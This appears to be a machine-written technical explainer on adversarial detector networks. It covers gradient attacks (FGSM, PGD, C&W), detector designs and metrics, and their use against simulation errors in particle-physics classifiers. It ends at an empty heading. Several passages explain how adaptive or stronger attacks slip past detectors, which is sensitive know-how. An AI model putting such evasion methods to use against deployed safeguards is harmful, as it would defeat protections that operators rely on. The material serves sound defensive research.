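# Adversarial detector networks: how to train and test them, and what they cost in clean signal

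## What an adversarial detector does, and the quantities that measure it

An adversarial detector is a neural network that works alongside another network, a classifier, and flags inputs altered so that the classifier gets them wrong. These inputs are called adversarial examples. An evasion attack produces them by changing inputs when the trained classifier is in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, which corrupts the training itself. Two research groups independently showed in 2013 how to produce adversarial examples for neural networks, and fraudsters have since used cruder forms of evasion against face recognition systems and phishing filters.

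Trained detectors date from early 2017. Earlier defences had tried to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly, but Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, judged that none had succeeded. Three groups instead trained networks to flag adversarial examples. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra output class for adversarial inputs. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to the classifier's inner layers. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network on the inputs themselves.

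Every adversarial detector also flags some unmodified inputs. In particle physics, where these detectors have recently been used for a purpose unrelated to security, some of those inputs are the rare events the experiment is looking for.

### How a small change flips a label

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called the input's features, and returns a label. A very simple classifier might multiply each of 100 features by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, add up the results, and assign class A if the total is above zero and class B otherwise. An input with a total of 0.8 is therefore assigned to class A. Shifting every feature by 0.1, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative, lowers the total by 0.01 per feature, or 1.0 altogether. The total is then −0.2, and the label changes to B.

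Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and typically move the total by only about 0.1. With four features instead of 100, even the aimed shifts would move it by just 0.04. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect. In a linear model, the damage grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than a fixed small amount. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s erred on 1.6% of the images. After aimed shifts of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it erred on 99%, though people can still read digits altered this much.

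The change to the input is called the perturbation. Common measures of its size are the largest change to any one feature (the L∞ distance, 0.1 in the example), the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs (L2, here 1.0) and the number of features changed (L0, here 100). In physics, a more natural unit is the uncertainty with which an instrument measures each feature.

### Three standard attacks

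Real classifiers are not simple sums, but an attacker who has the network can compute its gradient, which gives for each feature the direction in which a small change raises the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of fixed size ε in that direction for every feature at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This formula gives exactly the shifts described for the 100-feature classifier above. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient changes as the input changes.

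Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling the input back whenever it leaves a set of allowed perturbations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the attack by this set, so a claim of robustness applies only to that set. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around single images and reached nearly the same loss each time, which led them to conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

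Both methods spend a fixed budget. The attack in Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, usually shortened to C&W, looks for the smallest change that works. In the version relevant to detectors it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(highest score of any other class − score of the wanted class, −κ)

where the scores are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second rewards pushing the wanted (wrong) class ahead of the others, up to a lead of κ, so a larger κ gives adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong with more confidence. A search over c finds the balance. The strength of the attack matters a great deal to anyone testing a defence. One method, defensive distillation, had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and the C&W attacks succeeded against it every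 time.

### Where the detector sits

The classifier and the detector receive the same input. The classifier returns a label, and the detector returns a number between 0 and 1, which Metzen and colleagues interpret as the probability that the input is adversarial. If the number exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector flags the input and the system does not act on the label.

What happens to a flagged input depends on the application. Metzen and colleagues considered semi-autonomous machines such as cars, where a flag could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human, with a warning that someone may be manipulating the system. A person can also review flagged inputs one by one. NIST describes a commercial filter for phishing pages, a relative of the adversarial detector, that passes pages it is unsure about to security analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial pages among 4,600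 of these, or one in 46. Particle physicists have far more events than anyone could inspect, so they drop the ones the detector flags. In *Shapes are not enough*, by Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), the detector screens events before the classifier processes them, which requires running a second network on every event. Dropping is the harshest option because a clean event flagged by mistake is never reviewed.

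### Rare processes and imperfect simulations

A search at a particle collider looks for one rare process among many common ones. Each recorded collision is an event, and physicists describe it by features such as the momenta of its jets, which are sprays of particles. Events from the rare process are the signal and all others are the background. Physicists train a classifier on simulated events of both kinds and then run it on recorded data. The signal region is the part of feature space that the classifier labels signal. Finding more events there than expected from the background alone would be evidence for the process.

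The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio S/√B, the expected number of signal events divided by the square root of the expected number of background events. This ratio gives the excess in standard deviations when both numbers are large and the signal is a small part of the whole. Suppose theory predicts 100 signal events among 40,000 background events. The ratio is 100/200 = 0.5, and chance could easily produce an excess that small. A classifier that keeps half of the signal and 1% of the background leaves 50 signal events and 400 background events, which raises the ratio to 2.5. The share of signal events that the classifier keeps is called its signal efficiency, and a lower efficiency directly reduces S.

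Bechtle and colleagues are concerned that the simulation only approximates nature; they say security matters little in their field. Physicists test the simulation mainly by comparing it with recorded data in control regions, where they expect little signal. They compare individual features and the correlations between pairs of features, but a neural network can rely on joint patterns among dozens of features, which these comparisons do not cover. A simulation could therefore pass every check, and a classifier trained on it could still sort real events wrongly.

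Nachman and Shimmin (2019) first demonstrated this worry concretely in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*. They imagined a demon that intervenes between a physical process and its measurement, confusing the network as much as possible while staying as hard to notice as possible. They then built the demon as a second neural network and used it against a classifier that picked out jets from decaying Z bosons (the signal) among ordinary jets (the background), using about 200 low-level inputs per jet. The demon could shift each particle in a jet slightly, and its training penalised it for altering the mass and momentum of background jets. In the control region, the altered events agreed with the unaltered simulation within statistical error in mass, momentum and classifier output. Yet at the threshold an analyst would have chosen from the simulation, the sensitivity to a discovery was about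 25% lower than expected. Such a loss could lead an experiment to miss a new particle or rule out a correct theory with too much confidence.

The 25% is a stress test result, and Nachman and Shimmin interpret it cautiously. No adversary alters the data in a real experiment, and a real simulation error would do the same harm only if it resembled a worst case. The figure is also not an upper limit, because a cleverer attack might do more damage. Results from general-purpose attacks are even harder to interpret. *MiniFool* (2025), a paper on attacks for physics data, points out that the standard methods place no physical limits on the altered values and can produce impossible ones, such as negative pixel intensities.

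In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) limited the perturbations to what measurement error would allow. In their main test, they assumed a 2% uncertainty in the momenta, capped shifts at three times that, and favoured shifts spread evenly around zero. The perturbations changed the network's label for 2–3% of events across three classification tasks. When the task was to separate top-quark pairs from pairs of W bosons, the network's signal efficiency at a fixed background rejection fell from 0.600 to 0.580, while that of simple cuts on a few features stayed at 0.394. The network's efficiency fell by 0.013 and 0.011 in the other two tasks.

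Then they trained a second network, in effect an adversarial detector, to tell altered events from unaltered ones, but it did no better than guessing. This is discouraging for the use of detectors against simulation errors. CONSERVAttack, the less tightly constrained attack of Bechtle and colleagues, does leave traces that a network can learn, but the most realistic perturbations physicists have tried so far may leave none.

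### Counting what a detector gains and loses

To define the measures it helps to have one set of counts. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 clean (unaltered) signal events and 1,000 clean background events, and that an attacker has made an adversarial copy of each background event, trying to push it into the signal region. The attack changes the classifier's label for 600 of the copies. The detector then gives these invented results:

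| Test events | Number | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signal | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |
| Clean background | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| Adversarial, label changed | 600 | 510 | 90 |
| Adversarial, label unchanged | 400 | 240 | 160 |

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio | share of attacked events whose label changes | 600/1,000 = 0.60 |
| Detection rate | share of adversarial events flagged | 750/1,000 = 0.75 |
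| Corrected fooling ratio | share of attacked events whose label changes and that the detector lets through | 90/1,000 = 0.09 |
| False positive rate | share of clean events flagged | 160/2,000 = 0.08 |
| Clean efficiency | share of clean events let through | 1,840/2,000 = 0.92 |
| Clean-signal efficiency | share of clean signal events let through | 880/1,000 = 0.88 |

The fooling ratio compares the classifier's labels before and after the attack, without using the true class. An event therefore counts as fooled even if the attack changes a wrong label to the right one. The ratio measures how unstable the classifier's labels are, which differs slightly from its error rate.

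In the corrected fooling ratio, "removing the flagged events" seems to mean removing them only from the count of fooled events, not from the total. In a toy example, Bechtle and colleagues report a fooling ratio of 0.354, a detection rate of 0.568 and a corrected ratio of 0.153, which equals 0.354 × (1 − 0.568). The arithmetic also suggests that their detection rate covers only the adversarial events that fooled the classifier. In the table above that rate is 510/600 = 0.85, so the corrected ratio is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. Removing the flagged events from the total as well would give 90/250 = 0.36. Using the overall detection rate of 0.75 would give 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 and understate the detector's benefit.

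Clean efficiency can hide the loss that matters most, which is the loss of signal. Half the events in the test set above are signal, but the search described earlier has one signal event for every 400 background events. At that ratio, the same detector would have a clean efficiency of 0.96, because the background dominates the average, but it would still reject 12% of the signal. Clean-signal efficiency does not depend on the ratio of signal to background.

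All of these numbers except the plain fooling ratio depend on the detector's threshold. At a lower threshold, the detector flags more adversarial events and more clean ones. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial event a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. On the top-quark task, the network that Flek and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.495.

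Papers also differ in which outcome they call positive. Metzen and colleagues label adversarial inputs 1 and clean ones 0, while Bechtle and colleagues do the reverse. "True positive rate" means the fraction of adversarial inputs flagged in the first convention and the clean efficiency in the second, so published figures need converting before they can be compared. In the values above, a flag is the positive outcome.

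### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but doesn't know that a detector exists, and the resulting attack is often called oblivious. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector and attack that, hoping that the adversarial examples will also fool the real one, as they often do. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters. Attacks that aim to fool the classifier and detector together are called adaptive.

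The more familiar terms white-box, gray-box and black-box, which NIST also uses, describe how much an attacker knows about the system as a whole. They can mislead when there are two networks, because an attack may have full access to the classifier and ignore the detector. For example, Bechtle and colleagues call their robustness tests grey-box because the attack uses the classifier's architecture and training data but not its weights. The same tests are oblivious with respect to the detector.

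Carlini and Wagner regard the oblivious test as the bare minimum, because a detector that fails it will also fail the other two. Even that test's result depends on the attack used. Grosse and colleagues caught over 80% of adversarial inputs on two of their three datasets, but acknowledged in a footnote that later optimization-based attacks can defeat their method with more computation. For a security system, it is prudent to assume a perfect-knowledge attacker, although Metzen and colleagues note that this is a demanding assumption, since a system often shows users the classifier's output but rarely the detector's. Errors in physics simulations have no target and cannot adapt to a detector, so the oblivious attack is a closer match for them, though even it assumes that the error happens to point in the most damaging direction.

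## Making the adversarial examples the detector learns from

Physicists don't know which events a simulation got wrong, since they would fix the simulation if they did, so they cannot train a detector on those events. Instead, they attack their own classifier and use the resulting adversarial events as stand-ins. The detector learns whatever separates these events from clean ones, including quirks of the method that made them. What the detector learns therefore depends on which attack the developer uses, how strong it is, which classes it alters, whether failed attempts stay in the training set, and how many events there are.

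### Choosing an attack

The fast gradient sign method, PGD and C&W all limit or minimise the change to each input. That makes sense for images, which people look at one at a time. Physicists compare whole samples, so an attack meant to imitate an unnoticed simulation error has to preserve the sample's properties.

*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that preserves some of those properties. It picks several features of an event and replaces each value with a random draw from that feature's overall distribution, repeating this up to 100 times or until the classifier's label changes. The method needs no gradients and leaves the distribution of each feature almost unchanged, but it shrinks the correlations among the shuffled features towards zero. The paper uses the attack to retrain classifiers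 so that they rely more on correlations. It is less useful for training a detector, because physicists already compare correlations and would notice the damage without one.

Bechtle and colleagues designed CONSERVAttack to preserve each feature's marginal distribution and the correlations between pairs of features.

### CONSERVAttack step by step

The attack works on a whole sample at once.

1. For each event, take the sign of the loss gradient, as the fast gradient sign method does. This gives each feature a direction, up or down.
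2. For each feature, list candidate changes in that direction. The smallest has size p_min and the rest follow at intervals of ε_step.
3. Score each candidate by how much it would distort the sample.
4. Apply the candidate with the lowest score. If every candidate would exceed a preset cap on the distortion, leave the feature alone.
5. Repeat, ten times in the published runs. Once an event's label has flipped, stop changing that event but keep counting it in the sample's statistics.

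The score in step 3 is

score = α · D_JS + β · Δ_F

where α and β are weights that the user sets. D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures the change in the marginal distributions:

D_JS = √( ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m) ), with D(p‖m) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / m_k)

Here p and q are the clean and perturbed histograms of a feature, written as shares of events per bin, and m is their average. The distance is zero when the histograms agree. Δ_F measures the relative change in the correlation matrix C, the table of correlations between all pairs of features:

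Δ_F = ‖C_adv − C_clean‖ / ‖C_clean‖

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If two features have a correlation of 0.5 and the attack lowers it to 0.3, Δ_F is 0.18.

The fooling comes entirely from the direction chosen in step 1. The score is used only to choose how far to move in that direction, and it has no term that favors fooling the classifier.

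To see how the histogram part works, suppose a sample has ten events, and one event in the first bin of a feature could move to either the second bin or the fourth.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | D_JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Event moves to bin 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| Event moves to bin 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.110 |

With n events, each move subtracts 1/n from the old bin and adds 1/n to the new one, so the program updates two numbers instead of recounting the sample. A similar shortcut updates the correlations. If the two moves affect the correlations equally, the attack chooses bin 2.

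The score does not directly restrict changes to individual events. In the example, if another event later moves from bin 2 to bin 1, the histogram returns exactly to its clean state, although two events have changed. Large changes to single events can cancel in this way, and a change within one bin leaves D_JS unchanged. The distance also depends on sample size. In a sample of 1,000 events with the same proportions, the move to bin 2 would produce a distance of only 0.0009.

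### The physics data and the attack results

Bechtle and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. For the Higgs task, they used events from a public machine-learning competition. The ATLAS collaboration's *Dataset from the ATLAS Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge 2014* (2014) describes these events as full simulations of one of the large particle detectors at CERN. The signal events, in which Higgs bosons decay to pairs of tau particles, are mixed with several backgrounds. Each event has 30 features, some measured directly, such as the momentum of a tau, and others computed from those measurements, such as the ratio of two momenta. The training set holds about 150,000 events.

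The jet-tagging task is to tell jets in top-quark-pair events from jets in W-boson-pair events, using simulations from CMS, another CERN experiment. The features are the momentum and two angles of each of the 30 leading particles in a jet. Three of these 90 numbers are constant after preprocessing, which leaves 87. The training set has about 280,000 events.

The researchers trained ten classifiers per task from different random starting points and attacked each one.

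| Task | Features | Fooling ratio | D_JS | Δ_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 30 | 0.89 | below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | below 0.2 |
| Jet tagging | 87 | 0.675 | 0.045 | 0.182 |

Bechtle and colleagues acknowledge that there is no set threshold for when such distortions become significant, and they judged them by eye. By a rough calculation, two independent samples of 100,000 events from the same distribution, sorted into the 200 bins used here, would differ by a D_JS of about 0.02 through chance alone, and two samples of 25,000 by about 0.045. The attack therefore changes the marginal distributions by about as much as statistical noise would. The changes in the correlations look larger than noise. Taken at face value, a Δ_F of 0.182 across 87 features means a typical change of at least 0.02 in each correlation, while chance would produce about 0.009 between samples of 25,000. A physicist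 who tested the correlations formally, rather than comparing two coloured matrices, might well notice the attack on the jets.

In a variant on the Higgs data, the researchers preserved the statistics only in a control region, defined by a cut on the reconstructed mass, and let the attack change events freely elsewhere. This setup is more realistic. The fooling ratio was close to 1 outside the control region, lower inside it, and nearly 0.8 overall. D_JS in the control region was about 0.05.

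### Strength, and how far a detector transfers

These fooling ratios are far above the 2–3% that Flek and colleagues (2026) obtained when they limited each event's changes to measurement error, a limit CONSERVAttack does not have. They also tried a C&W-style attack with the same limits, in which raising κ, the margin by which the classifier must be wrong, fooled the classifier more often but made the perturbations less realistic. A developer who wants many adversarial events therefore has to accept less realistic ones, which are easier to detect.

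A detector trained on perturbations of one strength may not work on those of another. In 2017 Metzen and colleagues trained detectors on perturbations of one maximum size and tested them on others, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Detectors trained on small perturbations caught large ones reasonably well, but those trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones.

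Transfer between attacks was uneven. The table gives detection accuracy on ten classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where guessing scores 0.50. "Iterative" is a repeated fast gradient sign method, much like PGD, and DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. L2 and L∞ indicate the distance measure each version uses.

| Trained on | Fast gradient sign | Iterative L∞ | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L∞ |
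|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative L∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative L2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool L2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool L∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The detectors trained on DeepFool did well on every attack, while the one trained on the fast gradient sign method scored only 0.61 on DeepFool L2. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. This is consistent with the result for perturbation size, because a "stronger" attack here is one that fools the classifier with changes that are harder to detect. In both cases, training on subtle changes prepares a detector for obvious ones. There are exceptions. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly. On ImageNet,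 a detector trained on small iterative L2 perturbations did no better than guessing, but one trained on perturbations three times as large detected the small ones with 78% accuracy, so the small perturbations were detectable even though training on them had failed.

Recent detectors transfer better to attacks they weren't trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for models that match images to text descriptions. The detector is a small network that takes 43 numbers as input, mostly summaries of how strongly an image matches 70 general text prompts. It was trained on PGD alone and tested on four other attacks, including C&W and one that warps the image instead of changing pixel values. Over three datasets and three models, its AUC averaged 94.8% and ranged from 90.13% to 99.81%. Detectors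 trained on the same attack they were tested on averaged 98.5%, with a range of 91.04% to 99.95%.

An average AUC drop of under four points could still mean missing several times as many adversarial images. In a separate test, at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, a reduced version of the detector with an AUC of 94.7% caught 74% of adversarial images, while the full version, with an AUC of 98.7%, caught 93%. These figures do not carry over exactly, because curves with the same area can have different shapes. All the pixel-changing attacks with a fixed budget also used the same budget as the PGD training examples. The tests therefore don't show whether a detector trained on large perturbations would catch small ones, which Metzen's detectors failed to do.

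Two other recent papers report similar successes. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 95.22% for its best detector over 16 pairings of training and test attacks. It describes the training and test attacks as disjoint, but four attacks allow only 12 pairings of different attacks, so some of the test sets probably included the training attack. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained detectors on the fast gradient method and PGD and tested them on C&W. Its own detector caught every adversarial image, with an accuracy of 97.5% over clean and adversarial images together. Transfer depends heavily on the detector, though, as the four others it compared caught between 45% and 90% of adversarial images, and one had an overall accuracy of 49.5%, no better than guessing.

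In physics, the grey-box tests of Bechtle and colleagues measure transfer only between copies of the classifier, not between attacks, because the training and test events came from CONSERVAttack at the same settings. Those settings were coarser than the ones behind the 0.89 fooling ratio. On the Higgs data, the smallest candidate change was 0.003, compared with 0.0005 in the main attack. Going by Metzen's results, the detector could do worse on the finer perturbations.

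### Weak attacks flatter a detector

When training and test examples come from the same weak attack, a detector can look much better than it is. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector of Metzen and colleagues and confirmed that it caught 99% of adversarial images from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. They then switched to the C&W attack, which was still oblivious to the detector. The best detector they could train caught 81% of these images while flagging 28% of clean ones.

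Other detectors they tested showed the same pattern. The detectors of Grosse and Gong caught nearly all the images from simple attacks, but on CIFAR-10 they had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. Li and colleagues had reported that the first stage of their detector caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. Against C&W, that stage caught 62% at a false positive rate of 37% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Part of the decline may come from the change of dataset, since the original result was for ImageNet.

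Metzen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Many different perturbations can fool a classifier on any given image, and a detector can succeed only if the attack selects among them in a regular way. The fast gradient sign method is very regular because it shifts nearly every pixel by exactly ε. C&W searches for the smallest change that works on each image, so its perturbations have less of a common pattern.

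The choice of dataset can also make a detector look better than it is. Carlini and Wagner found that a method that seemed to separate clean from adversarial digits by a general statistical property depended on the border pixels of MNIST images, which are nearly always zero until an attack changes them. The difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

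The Higgs data may contain similar giveaways. Its features include the momenta of two particles and their ratio, and CONSERVAttack chooses the change to each feature separately. Preserving the correlations over a whole sample does not force the ratio to match in each event. Another feature is the number of jets, which should be a whole number. A detector could flag adversarial events from a wrong ratio or a fractional jet count, but this would be weak evidence that it can recognise a realistic simulation error, which would normally have neither flaw. Bechtle and colleagues do not report a test for this. A simple precaution would be to perturb only the measured quantities and recompute the rest.

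### Which events to attack and which to keep

Simulation errors can move background into the signal region, which can imitate a discovery, or move signal out of it, which can hide one. Attacking both classes trains the detector on both kinds of error. In the toy problem, Bechtle and colleagues attacked only the background, so every adversarial event is a background event, and the detector can partly succeed by learning what background looks like among the signal. Attacking only one class also makes the changes harder to hide. The attack tends to push signal and background in opposite directions along any feature that separates them, so the shifts can partly cancel in the combined histogram if both are attacked. The toy attack visibly distorted the marginal distributions. Bechtle and colleagues attribute this to the problem having only two features, but attacking only the background may have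 contributed.

Attacks also fail on some events, and developers differ on whether to train the detector on those failures. Metzen and colleagues paired every clean image with its perturbed copy, whether or not the label had changed, which gave them equal numbers of each. Bechtle and colleagues trained their detector only on adversarial events that fooled the classifier. This makes sense for CONSERVAttack because it can skip any change that distorts the sample too much. Some failed events may therefore be almost identical to the originals, and labelling them adversarial would hinder the detector's training.

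The drawback is that the class balance then depends on the success of the attack. If the developer starts with N clean events and attacks a copy of each, a fooling ratio F leaves N clean events and F·N adversarial ones. A well-trained detector's output reflects these proportions. For an ambiguous event, one that is equally typical of clean and adversarial events, the output is

F / (1 + F)

which is 0.47 for a fooling ratio of 0.9 and 0.33 for a ratio of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector trained on the more successful attack will flag more borderline events. It will have a higher detection rate and a lower clean efficiency, even if it is no better at telling the two kinds of event apart. Giving the rarer class more weight in training, or adjusting the threshold, corrects for this. The AUC barely changes, because it depends only on how the detector ranks events.

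Keeping only the successful adversarial events could also teach the detector to flag borderline events in general, including clean ones. Flek and colleagues found that most of the events their attack flipped were already near the classifier's decision threshold. Using only the unaltered originals of the successful adversarial events as clean training events would remove that shortcut.

### How many events

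Bechtle and colleagues studied sample size while investigating whether their main attack succeeded by exploiting non-linear relationships between variables. The attack preserves Pearson correlations, which measure only linear relationships. To find out, they replaced Pearson correlation with distance correlation, which is zero only when two variables are independent.

The shortcut for Pearson correlations needs a number of operations proportional to the number of features, which is 30 for the Higgs data. Distance correlation, the stricter measure, needs far more because it compares every pair of events for every pair of features. With 2,500 events, that is about 5.6 billion operations per candidate change. The researchers therefore made only 2,500 adversarial events for training and 1,000 for testing, and cut the clean training set to match. For comparison, they repeated the Pearson version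 with equally few events, and they ran each version five times.

Both small-sample attacks fooled the classifier less often than the full-size attack had, and distance correlation lowered the fooling ratio further. As in the histogram example, each change shifts the statistics more in a small sample, so the attack reaches its caps sooner. The detectors also did worse. The gap between the initial and corrected fooling ratios shrank considerably for both versions, and the corrected ratios were higher than in the full-size study, even though the attacks were weaker. To find out why, the researchers trained detectors on increasing numbers of Pearson-based events, always half clean and half adversarial. The AUC rose noticeably with the size of the training set, so the detectors trained on 2,500 adversarial events could still have improved with more data. Testing a detector with a small set of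 adversarial events may therefore measure the shortage of data more than the difficulty of the task.

At equal sample size, the detectors for the two versions had almost the same AUC. The Pearson detector caught somewhat more adversarial events but also wrongly flagged more clean ones. Bechtle and colleagues attribute this to the class balance, because the Pearson attack succeeded more often and its training set therefore contained more adversarial events.

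The attack settings also differed, so the comparison is not clean. For distance correlation, the smallest candidate change was 0.07 in the training events and 0.01 in the test events, so that detector was tested on finer perturbations than it was trained on. The Pearson version used 0.005 for both. Metzen's detectors transferred poorly from large perturbations to small ones, so the mismatch may account for some of the adversarial events that the distance-correlation detector missed. Distance correlation also constrains only pairs of features, so an attack can still alter patterns among three or more.

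## Building and training the network

Once the clean and adversarial events are ready, the developer chooses the detector's input, which can be the classifier's input, its internal activations, or its output scores. Alternatively, the classifier can detect adversarial inputs itself if the developer gives it an extra output class for them. The choice affects how much computation is needed, how well the classifier performs, and how much work it takes to replace the classifier later.

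### What the detector sees

The simplest detector is an ordinary two-class network that reads the same input as the classifier. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, built one for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and it distinguished clean from adversarial images with more than 99% accuracy. Training the detector requires the classifier only to generate adversarial images, so the detector can be placed in front of a finished system without modifying it. At run time, the system has to run a second complete network in addition to the classifier.

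After training on fast-gradient-sign images with changes of 0.03 per pixel, the detector caught practically all images with changes of 0.03 or more, but only 0.3% of those with changes of 0.01. In each of Gong and colleagues' tests, it recognised either nearly all of the adversarial images or nearly none. That would make sense if it relied on a single regularity in the attack, such as the fixed step size.

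The detector of Metzen and colleagues branches off from one of the classifier's inner layers and reads its activations, the numbers that the layer computes. The detector can be small because the classifier has already extracted patterns from the image. According to *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), activations are informative because adversarial perturbations often leave a network's early layers largely intact and then cause abrupt changes at a few deeper ones. But an inner-layer detector needs access to the classifier's internals, and it cannot screen events before the classifier runs. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a detector for raw inputs and another for activations, so developers don't have to write either design from scratch.

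Output scores are the most compact input for a detector. Adding random noise to an adversarial image often undoes part of the attack, so the score of the true class rises. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, started from an earlier statistical test that uses this effect. Their detector receives an image's ten class scores and the average scores of 256 noisy copies. It has two hidden layers of 100 nodes, about 12,000 weights in total, and they trained it on only 800 images and their adversarial versions. Against a PGD attack that used the C&W loss, it caught 99.9% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%, while the statistical test caught 96.6%. With a tenth of the noise, the detector still caught 97.8%, while the test caught only 38.2%.

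The drawback is that the classifier has to process every input 257 times. The design would also suit physics poorly, because the classifiers that Bechtle and colleagues use have a single output, so a detector of this kind would receive only two numbers per event.

Grosse and colleagues built the detector into the classifier. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked it, and then trained a new network with an extra class for adversarial inputs, using batches that were two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial. This design adds almost nothing to the run time, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8% on MNIST, from 95.4% to 93.4% on a small breast cancer dataset, and by 0.2 percentage points on Android malware. False alarms account for part of the loss, since the MNIST network assigned 0.5% of clean digits to the adversarial class.

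Adding the extra class also requires retraining the classifier, which can change the label of any event. Physicists would then have to repeat the studies they used to validate the classifier.

Detection seems to work about equally well whether the detector is a separate network or an extra class in the classifier. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both designs and trained them on digits altered by the C&W attack. The separate network, designed by Gong and colleagues, reached 98% accuracy, and the extra class caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits. Both did badly on CIFAR-10.

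| Detector reads | Extra work per input | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | A second full network | None |
| Inner layer | A small network | None, but the detector needs its activations |
| Output scores | A tiny network and 256 more classifier runs | None |
| Raw input, through an extra class | Almost none | Complete retraining, with some loss of accuracy |

### The training procedure

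The steps are much the same for every design with a separate detector.

1. Split the clean data into training, validation and test sets, and train the classifier on the training set.
2. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights no longer change.
3. Attack the frozen classifier on all three sets, and keep each adversarial copy in the same set as its original.
4. Replace the old labels, such as signal and background, with 0 for clean and 1 for adversarial.
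5. Train the detector on the training set by minimising the cross-entropy loss.
6. After each pass through the training data, measure the detector on the validation set. Keep the version that does best.
7. Measure that version on the test set.

Freezing the classifier keeps the adversarial examples from going out of date, because they target one particular set of weights. It also prevents an inner-layer detector from changing the classifier's labels while the detector trains.

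The validation and test sets need their own adversarial copies because a network can memorise its training data. The classifier's activations and scores may also differ between its training images and new ones, so a detector that takes them as input could learn patterns from the training images that are absent from new data. Hosseini and colleagues avoided this by training the detector on images from the validation set. Metzen and colleagues trained both networks on the same 45,000 images and chose the best version of each on the same 5,000 validation images.

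The cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ ln d(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − d(xᵢ)) ]

where n is the number of events, yᵢ is the label of event i, and d(xᵢ) is the detector's output, a number between 0 and 1. For each event, one of the two terms is zero. A clean event with an output of 0.1 adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the sum. If the output is 0.9, it adds 2.303, so a confident mistake is about 22 times as costly as a confident correct answer. Minimising the loss pushes the output towards the probability that an event is adversarial, given the mix of events in the training set.

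The formula also gives a quick check on training. A detector that returns 0.5 for every event has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If the training set is half clean and half adversarial and the loss stays near 0.693, the detector has learned nothing.

The loss gives every clean event the same weight, whether it is signal or background. If a training set has three clean background events for every clean signal event, wrongly flagging a given share of the signal adds only a third as much to the loss as wrongly flagging the same share of the background. A developer who wants to protect the signal can multiply the terms for clean signal events by a weight greater than 1, but the detector will then miss more adversarial events that resemble signal.

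### Attaching a detector to an image classifier

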